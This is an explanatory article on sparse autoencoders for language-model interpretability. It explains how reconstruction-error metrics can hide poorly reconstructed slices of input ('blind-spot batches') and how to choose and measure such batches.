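# Blind-spot batches: finding the inputs a sparse autoencoder reconstructs poorly

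## Sparse autoencoders, reconstruction error and the meaning of a blind spot

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a larger network as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, use SAEs to look for parts of a language model's internal state that a person can understand. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original state and the SAE's approximation, and researchers usually report it as a single average over a large sample of ordinary text. A blind-spot batch is a set of inputs chosen so that researchers can measure the error on them separately and find kinds of input whose high error doesn't show in the average.

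### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. You can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Image models produce the same kind of list for each patch of a picture.

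Most work on SAEs concerns transformers, the design behind current language models, and in particular their residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the residual stream at a given layer as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the output of every component up to that point. Earlier layers pass information to later ones only through this vector, so an analyst who could read it would know a good deal about what the model is doing.

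Reading an activation number by number does not work well, because a single neuron (one unit of the network) often responds to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, so it gives each property a direction in the space and lets the directions overlap. The properties a network represents are called features. If this explanation is right, and if features combine by addition, then an activation is approximately a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. Recovering that sum would replace thousands of hard-to-interpret numbers with a short list of meaningful ones.

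Both assumptions remain hypotheses. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed responses can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. Some representations also do not fit the additive picture.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ entries. The SAE processes it in two steps:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

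The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and applies an activation function $\sigma$, which sets most of the results to zero. (Despite its name, the activation function is a fixed rule inside the SAE, separate from the activation $x$.) The output $f(x)$ is a list of $M$ non-negative numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The second line is the decoder. Each of the $M$ entries has its own direction, a column $d_i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by its direction and adds up the products. The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

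Each of the $M$ units is a latent, and the full set of their directions is the dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the word "latent" to distinguish what the SAE learns from the features that the language model is supposed to contain. Earlier papers called both features. The distinction matters because a latent may match a feature, a fragment or mixture of features, or nothing of interest.

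*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for seven Qwen models, gives an idea of current sizes. The activations have between 2,048 and 5,120 entries, and the dictionaries have between about 33,000 and 131,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on any one token. The number of active latents is called L0. When it varies from token to token, researchers report its average.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small over a very large collection of activations:

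$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, $S$, grows as the list $f(x)$ becomes less sparse, and the number $\lambda$ sets the weight of $S$.

A toy case shows how accepting some reconstruction error can lower the total loss. Suppose the activation is $(3.1, 4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first two latents, with strengths 3.1 and 4, reconstruct the activation exactly. The third latent alone, at strength 5, gives $(3, 4)$ and leaves a squared error of 0.01. If $S$ counts active latents, the exact solution has a loss of $2\lambda$ and the approximate one has a loss of $0.01 + \lambda$, so the approximation has the lower loss for any $\lambda$ above 0.01. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, note that for a given training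 method and dictionary size, one typically cannot increase sparsity without losing accuracy.

Zero reconstruction error would not in itself be a sign of success either. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) observes that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, but would reveal no structure.

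Early SAEs used the L1 penalty for $S$, which is the sum of the latents' strengths. It is easy to optimise, but it penalises the strength of active latents as well as their number. Training therefore pushes the strengths below their correct values, which adds reconstruction error. Two later designs avoid this.

- TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keeps the $k$ largest entries of the encoder's output, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty term.
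- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold below which its output is zero, and its penalty counts the active latents without regard to their strength.

The two designs treat unusual inputs differently. A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents, $k$, on every token, however complex the activation, while a JumpReLU SAE can use more on some tokens than on others. Both designs are widely used. *Qwen-Scope* fixes the number of active latents, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

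### What a single average leaves out

The squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers divide it by a baseline. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all tokens in the test. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. An SAE that returned the mean activation for every token would score 1.

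SAEs are usually tested on new text from the same distribution as their training data. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, computed their main scores on 2,048 such sequences of 1,024 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens. They reported FVU as well as delta loss, which is the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same two scores and a sample of the same size. Both scores are averages over the whole sample.

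Consider what such an average does with a small group of badly rebuilt tokens. Let 99% of tokens have an FVU of 0.10 and the remaining 1% an FVU of 0.60, and let the activations in both groups vary equally around the mean. The overall figure is

$$0.99 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.60 = 0.105$$

In a sample of 2.1 million tokens, about 21,000 (1%) have six times the error of the others, which raises the reported score from 0.100 to 0.105. Small changes in sparsity or dictionary size could easily produce a difference of that size. Even if the SAE failed completely on the 1%, doing no better than predicting the mean, the score would only reach 0.109.

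The equal-variance assumption also matters, because each group's FVU is weighted by its share of the total variance. If the rare group's activations had half the variance of the others, the overall FVU would be about 0.1025.

The same arithmetic applies when the error is concentrated in certain directions of the activation space. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that SAEs for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, produced by a few abnormally large values that the model writes into its residual stream. The SAEs reconstructed that direction almost exactly but left 33% of the variance outside it unexplained, so the headline score understated the error in the other directions by a factor of about 890. This result concerns directions rather than kinds of input, so it is not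 a blind spot in the sense used here. It does show, with measured data, that a summary FVU can be badly misleading, and the gap is far larger than in the invented example above.

The average excludes some inputs entirely. Lieberum and colleagues left the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text out of both training and scoring. Gao and colleagues used stretches of 64 tokens in all their experiments, so their scores don't measure how well an SAE reconstructs the thousandth token of a long document. These choices are reasonable for comparing SAEs on equal terms, but the resulting scores give little assurance about inputs unlike the sample. The training loss doesn't guard against this problem either, because it is an average over the same kind of text, so a poor fit on rare inputs has very little effect on either the training loss or the test score.

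### Slices, blind spots and batches

A slice is a subset of inputs that share a stated property, such as French text or tokens after position 1,000. A blind spot is a coherent slice on which the SAE reconstructs much worse than on the rest. With $D$ for all the inputs under consideration and $S$ for the slice,

$$\text{FVU}(S) \gg \text{FVU}(D \setminus S)$$

where $D \setminus S$ means everything in $D$ outside the slice. The definition carries over to SAEs one that Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, gave for classifiers.

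Coherence means that one description a person can understand covers the members of the slice. Without this requirement, every SAE would have blind spots, because any ranking of tokens by error has a worst 1%. Grouping tokens only by their high error doesn't help predict the error on new inputs, whereas a description such as "French text" lets an analyst expect poor reconstruction on untested French sentences.

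"Much worse" has no agreed threshold. An FVU of 0.60 against 0.10 clearly qualifies, and 0.12 against 0.10 hardly does. Between them, the judgement depends on what the analyst wants to use the SAE for. The slice is compared with the rest of the inputs because the overall FVU includes the slice. If half of all tokens had an FVU of 0.60 and the other half 0.10, again with equal variance, the overall FVU would be 0.35, and comparing 0.60 with 0.35 would greatly understate the gap.

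A blind-spot batch is a set of inputs chosen to test for a blind spot or to display one. The term is not an established one. The same kind of testing appears in published work under names such as subset evaluation, out-of-distribution evaluation (testing on inputs unlike the training data) and stress testing.

"Blind spot" has a second meaning in the SAE literature. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, uses it for a change of input that matters for a task but hardly alters the SAE's code $f(x)$, such as from "the patient received 3 doses" to "the patient received 8 doses". This kind of blind spot is a property of pairs of inputs, and it can vary independently of reconstruction. When Balogh added a training term that evened out the code's response to such changes, the weakest responses grew in all three language models tested, while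 reconstruction error on general text stayed practically the same.

Three other things are easy to mistake for a blind spot. One is a single badly reconstructed token. Some token in any sample will have the largest error, and that token alone does not show which other inputs the SAE would reconstruct as badly. There is still good reason to look for a pattern. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) found that a linear function of the activation predicts between 70% and 95% of the variation in the size of the error, and that larger SAEs do badly mostly on the same contexts as smaller ones. More inputs are needed to find out what property, if any, the badly reconstructed ones share.

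Poor prediction by the language model is different from poor reconstruction by the SAE. Prediction loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, while reconstruction error measures how well the SAE copies the model's internal state. A model may be unable to predict the next number in a list of random digits and still be in a state that the SAE reconstructs accurately. The two measures also tend to move in opposite directions over the course of a text. Language models tend to predict better at later positions, where they have more context, but the *Gemma Scope* tests found early tokens easier for SAEs to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues therefore discarded the first 200 tokens of every text from their analysis.

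A missing feature, meaning a feature of the network for which the SAE has no latent, can raise the error on the inputs where it occurs. But high error has other sources too, so a blind spot doesn't necessarily indicate a missing feature. Engels and colleagues separated the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder, then trained new SAEs on each. The SAEs trained on the remainder reconstructed it less well than the others reconstructed the predictable part, and their latents were harder to interpret, which suggests that the remainder contains fewer missing features. On a slice where the remainder dominates, adding latents might help little.

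Low error is equally weak evidence that an SAE has found all the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally be considered reasonably good, but recovered almost none of the features; one recovered 3 out of 3,200. A single latent can also miss inputs it should detect without making the reconstruction worse. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that does not activate on "short", because a more specific latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The decoder can still reconstruct the activation, but an analyst who used the first latent to detect words starting with S would miss "short".

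## Measuring reconstruction error on a batch

Researchers can score an SAE on a chosen batch with the same measures they use on a large corpus, but several of these measures mean something different when the inputs resemble one another. Some measures compare the reconstruction directly with the original activation. Others, such as delta loss, require splicing, or running the language model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation.

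### Squared error and its denominator

The simplest measure is the mean squared error of the batch,

$$\text{MSE}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

where $|B|$ is the number of tokens in the batch $B$. It is a steady measure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, followed four SAEs through training and found that no other score in a standard test suite separated them as clearly.

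FVU divides the squared error by a variance to correct for the scale of the activations. With a chosen batch, the analyst has to decide which variance to use. Suppose the squared error is 8 on a batch of very similar inputs. Their activations have a variance of 20 around the batch's own mean, while activations in the general corpus have a variance of 100. Dividing by 20 gives an FVU of 0.40, and dividing by 100 gives 0.08.

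Both figures are correct. Dividing the error by the batch's own variance measures how well the SAE captures differences among the batch's members, such as what distinguishes one French sentence from another. Dividing by the corpus variance puts all batches on a common scale, which shows whether the SAE makes larger errors on this batch than elsewhere.

A third option is to measure the batch's activations from the corpus mean $\bar{x}_D$ instead of the batch mean $\bar{x}_B$. The denominator then becomes

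$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \lVert x - \bar{x}_D \rVert^2 = \text{Var}(B) + \lVert \bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_D \rVert^2$$

If the squared distance between the two means is 60, the denominator is 80 and the FVU is 0.10. This version also credits the SAE for reproducing what the batch's inputs have in common, such as being in French.

Dividing by the batch's own variance can create a false blind spot. If the rest of the corpus has a squared error of 10 and a variance of 100, its FVU is 0.10. The batch's FVU of 0.40 is four times as high, even though its squared error is smaller. Dividing by the corpus variance can instead hide a real failure. An SAE that returned the batch mean for every member would erase all differences between them and still score 0.20.

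Papers also compute the numerator differently, so their figures are not always comparable. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes explained variance, which is normally one minus FVU, from the variance of the error. This ignores any error that is the same for every token. The omission can be serious on a batch, because the SAE may miss a component that all members share. If 6 of the 8 units of squared error were a constant offset, this formula would give an unexplained fraction of 2/20, or 10%, instead of 40%. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists a separate measure of systematic bias and an older explained-variance formula that it marks as incorrect.

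The order of averaging also affects the result. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gives two versions of a related ratio. One adds up all errors and all baselines before dividing, and the other divides within each group of tokens and then averages. If two texts each have a squared error of 10, and their variances are 1,000 and 20, the first version gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02. The second averages 0.01 and 0.5 to give 0.255. The first version can therefore hide a badly reconstructed text whose activations vary little.

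### Cosine similarity and the number of active latents

Cosine similarity measures whether the reconstruction points in the same direction as the activation:

$$\cos(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert}$$

*Mind the Tail* (2026) reports cosine similarity as a complement to FVU. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a reconstruction that points in the same direction as the activation but is half as long scores 1. It is also insensitive to small components. If 97% of an activation's squared length lies along one direction, a reconstruction that reproduces only the component along that direction scores $\sqrt{0.97}$, or about 0.985.

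L0 should be measured on the batch itself, because the corpus average may not apply. A TopK SAE has a fixed L0, so a more difficult batch raises its error. A JumpReLU SAE may activate twice as many latents on a difficult batch and keep its error ordinary, in which case only L0 shows the difficulty. Different SAEs compared on a batch should have similar L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *SAEBench*, the suite that Chanin audited, that many test scores correlate strongly with sparsity.

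During training, BatchTopK keeps the largest latent activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens receive more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold normally replaces this selection across the batch. Delisle and Tan used a fixed threshold for language models, but in an experiment on images they recalculated the cutoff for every test batch. Recalculating the cutoff keeps the average L0 at its target whatever the inputs are, and it makes the error on each input depend on which other inputs the analyst included. A fixed threshold avoids both effects.

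### Changes in the model's predictions

Squared error weights all directions of activation space equally, but later layers of the language model may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Delta loss reflects this dependence. It equals $H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{orig}}$, where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's average prediction loss on the batch and $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss after splicing in the SAE's reconstructions.

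Delta loss can disagree with FVU. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3 models with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. The higher target barely changed the variance explained but generally improved delta loss. In the smallest model, residual-stream SAEs in layers 2 to 4 had markedly worse delta loss, though they still explained substantial variance.

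Delta loss has a gap of its own, since it registers only the probability of the token that actually came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $v$, and $q(v)$ is the probability after splicing. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. If splicing swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the loss on this token does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). KL divergence is never negative, so changes on different tokens cannot cancel, as they can in delta loss. It does not show whether the predictions became better or worse, so it works best alongside delta loss.

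A third measure, loss recovered, rescales delta loss. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means no damage on average. *C²R* (2026) notes that scores of 1 or more occur when the spliced loss is no higher than the original, which can happen even when the reconstruction is imperfect.

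Zeroing the residual stream increases the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss with their largest SAE for GPT-4, but GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The baseline also varies between batches. If zeroing adds 9 nats to the loss on one batch and 3 on another, the same delta loss of 0.3 gives loss-recovered scores of 0.97 and 0.90. The KL score in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) has the same weakness because it also divides by the effect of zeroing. Delta loss and KL divergence in nats are safer for comparing batches.

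### Massive activations

All the measures based on squared error can fail when a few tokens have enormous activations. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs described earlier, which failed to explain 33% of the variance outside one direction, are the extreme case of a pattern that Delisle and Tan found across language models.

The pattern starts in the early layers, which write very large values into a few dimensions at a few tokens. Later layers direct much of their attention to these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. The activations at these tokens lie far from all others, along nearly the same line. This line is close to the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. Because variance depends on squared distance, the line can account for most of the total variance even when few tokens lie on it. In GPT-2, 1.4% of tokens had such large activations.

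Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten models, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance in the tokens under test. The parts of an error along PC1 and outside it are perpendicular, so their squares add up, and the same holds for the variance. The total FVU is therefore a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}$$

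The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, and error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term gives

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

For GPT-2, $w_1$ is about 0.970, so the factor is 1/0.030, or about 33. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the variance has a total FVU of 0.004, so it should leave about 13% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Direct measurement on test text gave 14%. The difference comes from rounding, because the approximation was accurate to within 0.2% for every model measured.

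| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 |

By total FVU, the SAE for Gemma-2-9B is about 180 times worse than the one for Qwen-2.5-7B. Outside PC1 it is clearly better.

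The same reversal can occur between batches, because $w_1$ depends on the tokens in the batch. Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE for Pythia-160M on text cut into pieces of different lengths. The total FVU was 0.024 for pieces of 128 tokens and 0.119 for pieces of 2,049 tokens, but the FVU outside PC1 was 0.194 for the short pieces and 0.178 for the long ones. The total rose because longer pieces contain proportionally fewer first tokens, which reduced PC1's share of the variance from 88% to 33%. An analyst who looked only at the total could mistake this rise for a blind spot for long contexts.

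This matters more for some SAEs than others. The median ratio between the two scores was 2.1 for *Gemma Scope 2* but 1.02 to 1.05 for the original *Gemma Scope* and two other released sets. Part of the difference comes from preprocessing. Gao and colleagues, for instance, scale every activation to the same length before computing the error, so a few long vectors can't dominate it.

The FVU outside PC1 cannot replace the total FVU, because the model uses PC1. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 component at its average value in Qwen-2.5-7B, the prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. An SAE that missed this component could make the model's predictions much worse and still have a low FVU outside PC1.

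To address this, they subtract the PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the output. In Qwen-2.5-7B this reduced the FVU outside PC1 by 34% and delta loss by 44%. In the other models the FVU fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%. The change also made the SAEs more reproducible. Before it, only 3 of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged GPT-2's predictions had a close counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start. After it, 73% of the top 50 had one.

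### Start-of-text tokens

Massive activations often occur at the first token of a text, so many researchers leave that token out of the score. In Delisle and Tan's tests, excluding it reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, and in Pythia-1.4B at 92%. An analyst who excludes the first token therefore still has to check $w_1$ on the remaining tokens.

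The start token should stay in the model's input even when the score excludes it, because deleting it changes the activations that the test is meant to measure. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without the start token, the first principal component still held 91% of the variance at positions after the first, compared with 3% when the token was present.

The evaluation should also exclude the kinds of tokens that were excluded from the SAE's training. The *Qwen-Scope* SAEs, for example, were trained without activations of extreme size. When Delisle and Tan tested one of them at layer 7 of an 8-billion-parameter model, the FVU over all tokens was 1.02, slightly worse than predicting the mean. Removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations reduced it to 0.24. At layer 18, the same step raised the FVU of a similar SAE from 0.23 to 0.33, because it reduced the variance by a larger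 proportion than the error.

When splicing in SAE reconstructions, the analyst should also keep the original activation for any kind of token the SAE was not trained on. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for GPT-2 without the extreme tokens. These SAEs did as well as standard ones on ordinary tokens, but when spliced in at every position, they gave a prediction loss of 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAEs.

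The analyst has to use the same rule for including or excluding tokens in both the batch and the comparison text. First tokens make up a tenth of a batch of ten-token sentences but only a thousandth of a set of thousand-token documents, so including them would affect the two scores very differently.

### Equal error can preserve different information

Even a carefully normalised error doesn't show which information the reconstruction has lost. An error of a given size could affect the direction that encodes a sentence's language or the one that encodes its tense. Deshpande proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and L0 while each preserves some property better than the other.

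In the simplest numerical case of the proof, the two activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The first SAE returns $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the second returns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$. Each has a total squared error of 0.25 and uses one latent per input. We then fit a linear formula, with a penalty on large weights, to predict whether an input has a certain property. We fit it separately on the original activations and on each SAE's reconstructions. For a property that only the first input has, the formula predicts 0.50 on that input from the original activations and from the second SAE's reconstructions, but 0.69 from the first SAE's. For a property that only the second input has, the two SAEs' results are swapped. The example is very mild, since both inputs remain easy to tell apart, but it shows that error and sparsity do not determine how a reconstruction affects predictions of a particular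 property.

Deshpande also found that such differences can occur in a real model. He trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2, adding a training term to one SAE in each pair that penalised this kind of change in predictions. The additional term reduced those changes by 10.6% to 11.4%, while the normalised reconstruction error differed by less than 0.4% within each pair. However, the standard SAE was clearly better for 9% to 10% of randomly chosen targets.

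His splicing results show that a good average KL divergence on general text does not guarantee good results on a particular task. On ordinary web text, the modified SAEs gave a slightly lower KL divergence than the standard ones. But on 2,048 prompts that required the model to choose the correct name from two, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the modified SAEs than with the standard ones. An analyst who cares about a particular task therefore needs to test the SAEs on it.

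Some dictionary defects may not affect reconstruction error at all, as with the latent for words starting with S that does not activate on "short". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes another defect of this kind, in which several latents share nearly the same direction but activate in different contexts. An analyst who studies only one of these latents sees only part of the concept.

### Which measures to report

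For a blind-spot batch, a useful report gives the following figures for the batch and for the comparison text, with the same rule for excluding tokens:

- the mean squared error, and the FVU against both the batch's own variance and the corpus variance
- PC1's share of the variance, and the FVU outside PC1, with the direction of PC1 estimated once on general text
- the average L0
- delta loss and KL divergence in nats.

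Percentiles are a helpful addition to the mean. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for every measure. If the mean error is high but the median is ordinary, a few tokens are raising the mean, and the batch as a whole may not be a blind spot.

No single figure is enough, because a high score can have several causes and the other figures are needed to tell them apart. A high FVU against the batch's own variance, together with an ordinary squared error, suggests that the FVU is high only because the inputs are similar to one another. If the total FVU is high but the FVU outside PC1 is ordinary, the batch probably contains fewer massive activations than the comparison text. A high FVU with a low KL divergence means that the SAE misses part of the activation that has little effect on the model's next-token predictions on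 these inputs. A low FVU with a high KL divergence means that the model is sensitive to the SAE's small error, although judging how sensitive requires comparing that error with random errors of the same size.

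## Choosing the inputs for a batch

An analyst can guess a property that the SAE may handle badly, such as being written in French, and test inputs that have it. This only finds failures that somebody thought of. Another way is to run the SAE on a large amount of text, collect the tokens with the largest errors and look for something they have in common. This can find unexpected failures, but it also produces patterns that don't hold on new text.

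### Starting from a hypothesis

The analyst first chooses a property that the SAE's training text may lack, such as a language, document length, format, subject or style. They then collect or write a test batch of inputs with that property and build a control batch, which should match the test batch in every other respect. The analyst runs both batches through the SAE, and the difference in their scores is an estimate of the property's effect. General text makes a poor control because it can differ from the test batch in other ways too. If French news articles have a higher error than English web pages, the cause could be the language, subject or length.

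For languages, translations solve much of this problem. FLORES-200 is a collection of sentences professionally translated into 200 languages. *DEPART* (2026), a study of why language models perform unequally across languages, used it because comparing internal states between languages requires holding the content fixed. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ran FLORES-200 sentences in ten languages, including English and French, through SAEs to look for latents specific to one language.

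In an example with invented figures, an analyst has 1,000 pairs of English sentences and their French translations, such as "The river flooded the village in spring" and "La rivière a inondé le village au printemps". The squared error averages 10 per English token and 15 per French token. Dividing by the corpus variance of 100 gives an FVU of 0.10 for English and 0.15 for French.

This gap could still have causes other than the language. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, cut French words into more pieces than English ones. The French sentences then run to later positions, where SAEs tend to have larger errors. Comparing only tokens from the same range of positions removes that difference. Word pieces may also be hard to reconstruct in any language. To check, the analyst can add a second control of English sentences with rare words, which the tokenizer splits about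 as often as the French ones. If their squared error is 14, split or rare words could explain 4 points of the 5-point gap between English and French, and "French text" would be a misleading name for the blind spot.

Other properties call for other controls, and each control leaves some difference in place.

| Property | Test batch | Matched control | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | French translations | English originals | Tokens per word |
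| Length | A passage after 3,000 tokens of text | The same passage after 100 tokens | The preceding text |
| Format | Facts laid out as a table | The same facts in sentences | Punctuation and repetition |
| Style | A story retold in archaic English | The story in modern English | Vocabulary |
| Subject | Legal contracts | News articles of equal length | Nearly all of the content |

Subject is the hardest property to match, because no existing text says the same thing as a given contract but about a different subject. Writing inputs specifically for the comparison gives more control. *CE-Bench* (2025), a test of how interpretable SAE latents are, uses 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories that GPT-4.1 wrote on 1,000 subjects. The stories in each pair differ in many ways, so they aren't strictly matched controls, but the same method could produce closer pairs. The same model should write both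 batches, because otherwise the difference in error may come from differences in how the two models write.

The analyst can also vary the SAE and keep the inputs fixed. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes two sets of SAEs for the same language models, identical except that one set was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on an equal mixture of 21 languages. It measured how well the SAEs could be used to change a model's output language, not how accurately they reconstructed activations. Scoring both sets on the English and French sentences would show whether the gap depends on the SAE's training data.

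The assumption that the training text lacks the property can be wrong too. "English" web text contains some French, and billions of tokens are too many to read through, so with a large model the analyst can usually say only that a property is rare. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a small language model and its SAEs on synthetic children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then adding typing errors to the test text.

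### Starting from the errors

A search through the errors needs no guess about the property. It takes a large pool of text as its input and ends with a description that the analyst can test:

1. Assemble a pool that is as varied as possible.
2. Run the language model and the SAE on it, and record each token's squared error along with its position and document.
3. Keep the worst tokens, for example the 1% with the largest errors.
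4. Group these tokens by similarity.
5. Describe in words what the members of each group share.
6. Collect new inputs that fit the description, build a matched control for them, and measure both.

If the pool contains no legal contracts, the search can't find a blind spot for contracts. If the analyst ranks tokens by raw squared error, the few tokens with massive activations may fill the list, so it is better to exclude them or rank by the error outside the first principal component. Limiting the number of tokens per document prevents a single strange document from supplying hundreds of neighbouring tokens that look like a large group.

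Grouping is the most delicate step, because the result depends on what counts as similar. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that activations in every model and layer tested were very similar to those the model computes for the current token alone. Clustering the activations, the obvious choice, may therefore just put commas in one group and the word "the" in another. Subtracting each token's average activation first would reduce this effect. The analyst could also cluster the reconstruction errors, since errors that point in the same direction may come from the same missing feature.

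The search can't stop after step 5, because the worst tokens were chosen for being reconstructed poorly. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, an image classifier gets 90% of pictures of zebras with people right. A method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the classifier fails on all such pictures.

A group of tokens can also appear among the worst reconstructed when the SAE handles that group as well as any other. Suppose a pool of 1,000,000 tokens includes 20,000 French ones, and the analyst keeps the 10,000 with the highest error. If the SAE reconstructs French as well as everything else, about 200 of the tokens kept will be French. These 200 form a coherent, accurately described group with very high error, but the other 19,800 French tokens are not among the worst. If 3,000 of the tokens kept were French, that would suggest a blind spot, because 15% of all French tokens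 would be among the worst, compared with 0.7% of the rest. A quick check is to count the tokens that fit the description but were not kept. Testing the description on new inputs is better, because the analyst may have fitted it to accidents of the pool. Significance tests can show whether the difference is large enough to be convincing.

### Methods built for image classifiers

Researchers developed automatic versions of this search for image classifiers, under the names slice discovery and blindspot discovery. PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, works on one class of images at a time. It takes the classifier's internal representation of each image, compresses it to a point in a plane and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate:

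$$R = [\,\bar{S};\; w \cdot H\,]$$

Here $\bar{S}$ holds the two coordinates in the plane, $H$ is the confidence, and $w$ sets how much the confidence counts. A standard clustering algorithm then groups images that the classifier represents similarly and classifies with similar confidence. PlaneSpot ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, so a large group with a moderate error rate can rank above a tiny group in which every image is misclassified.

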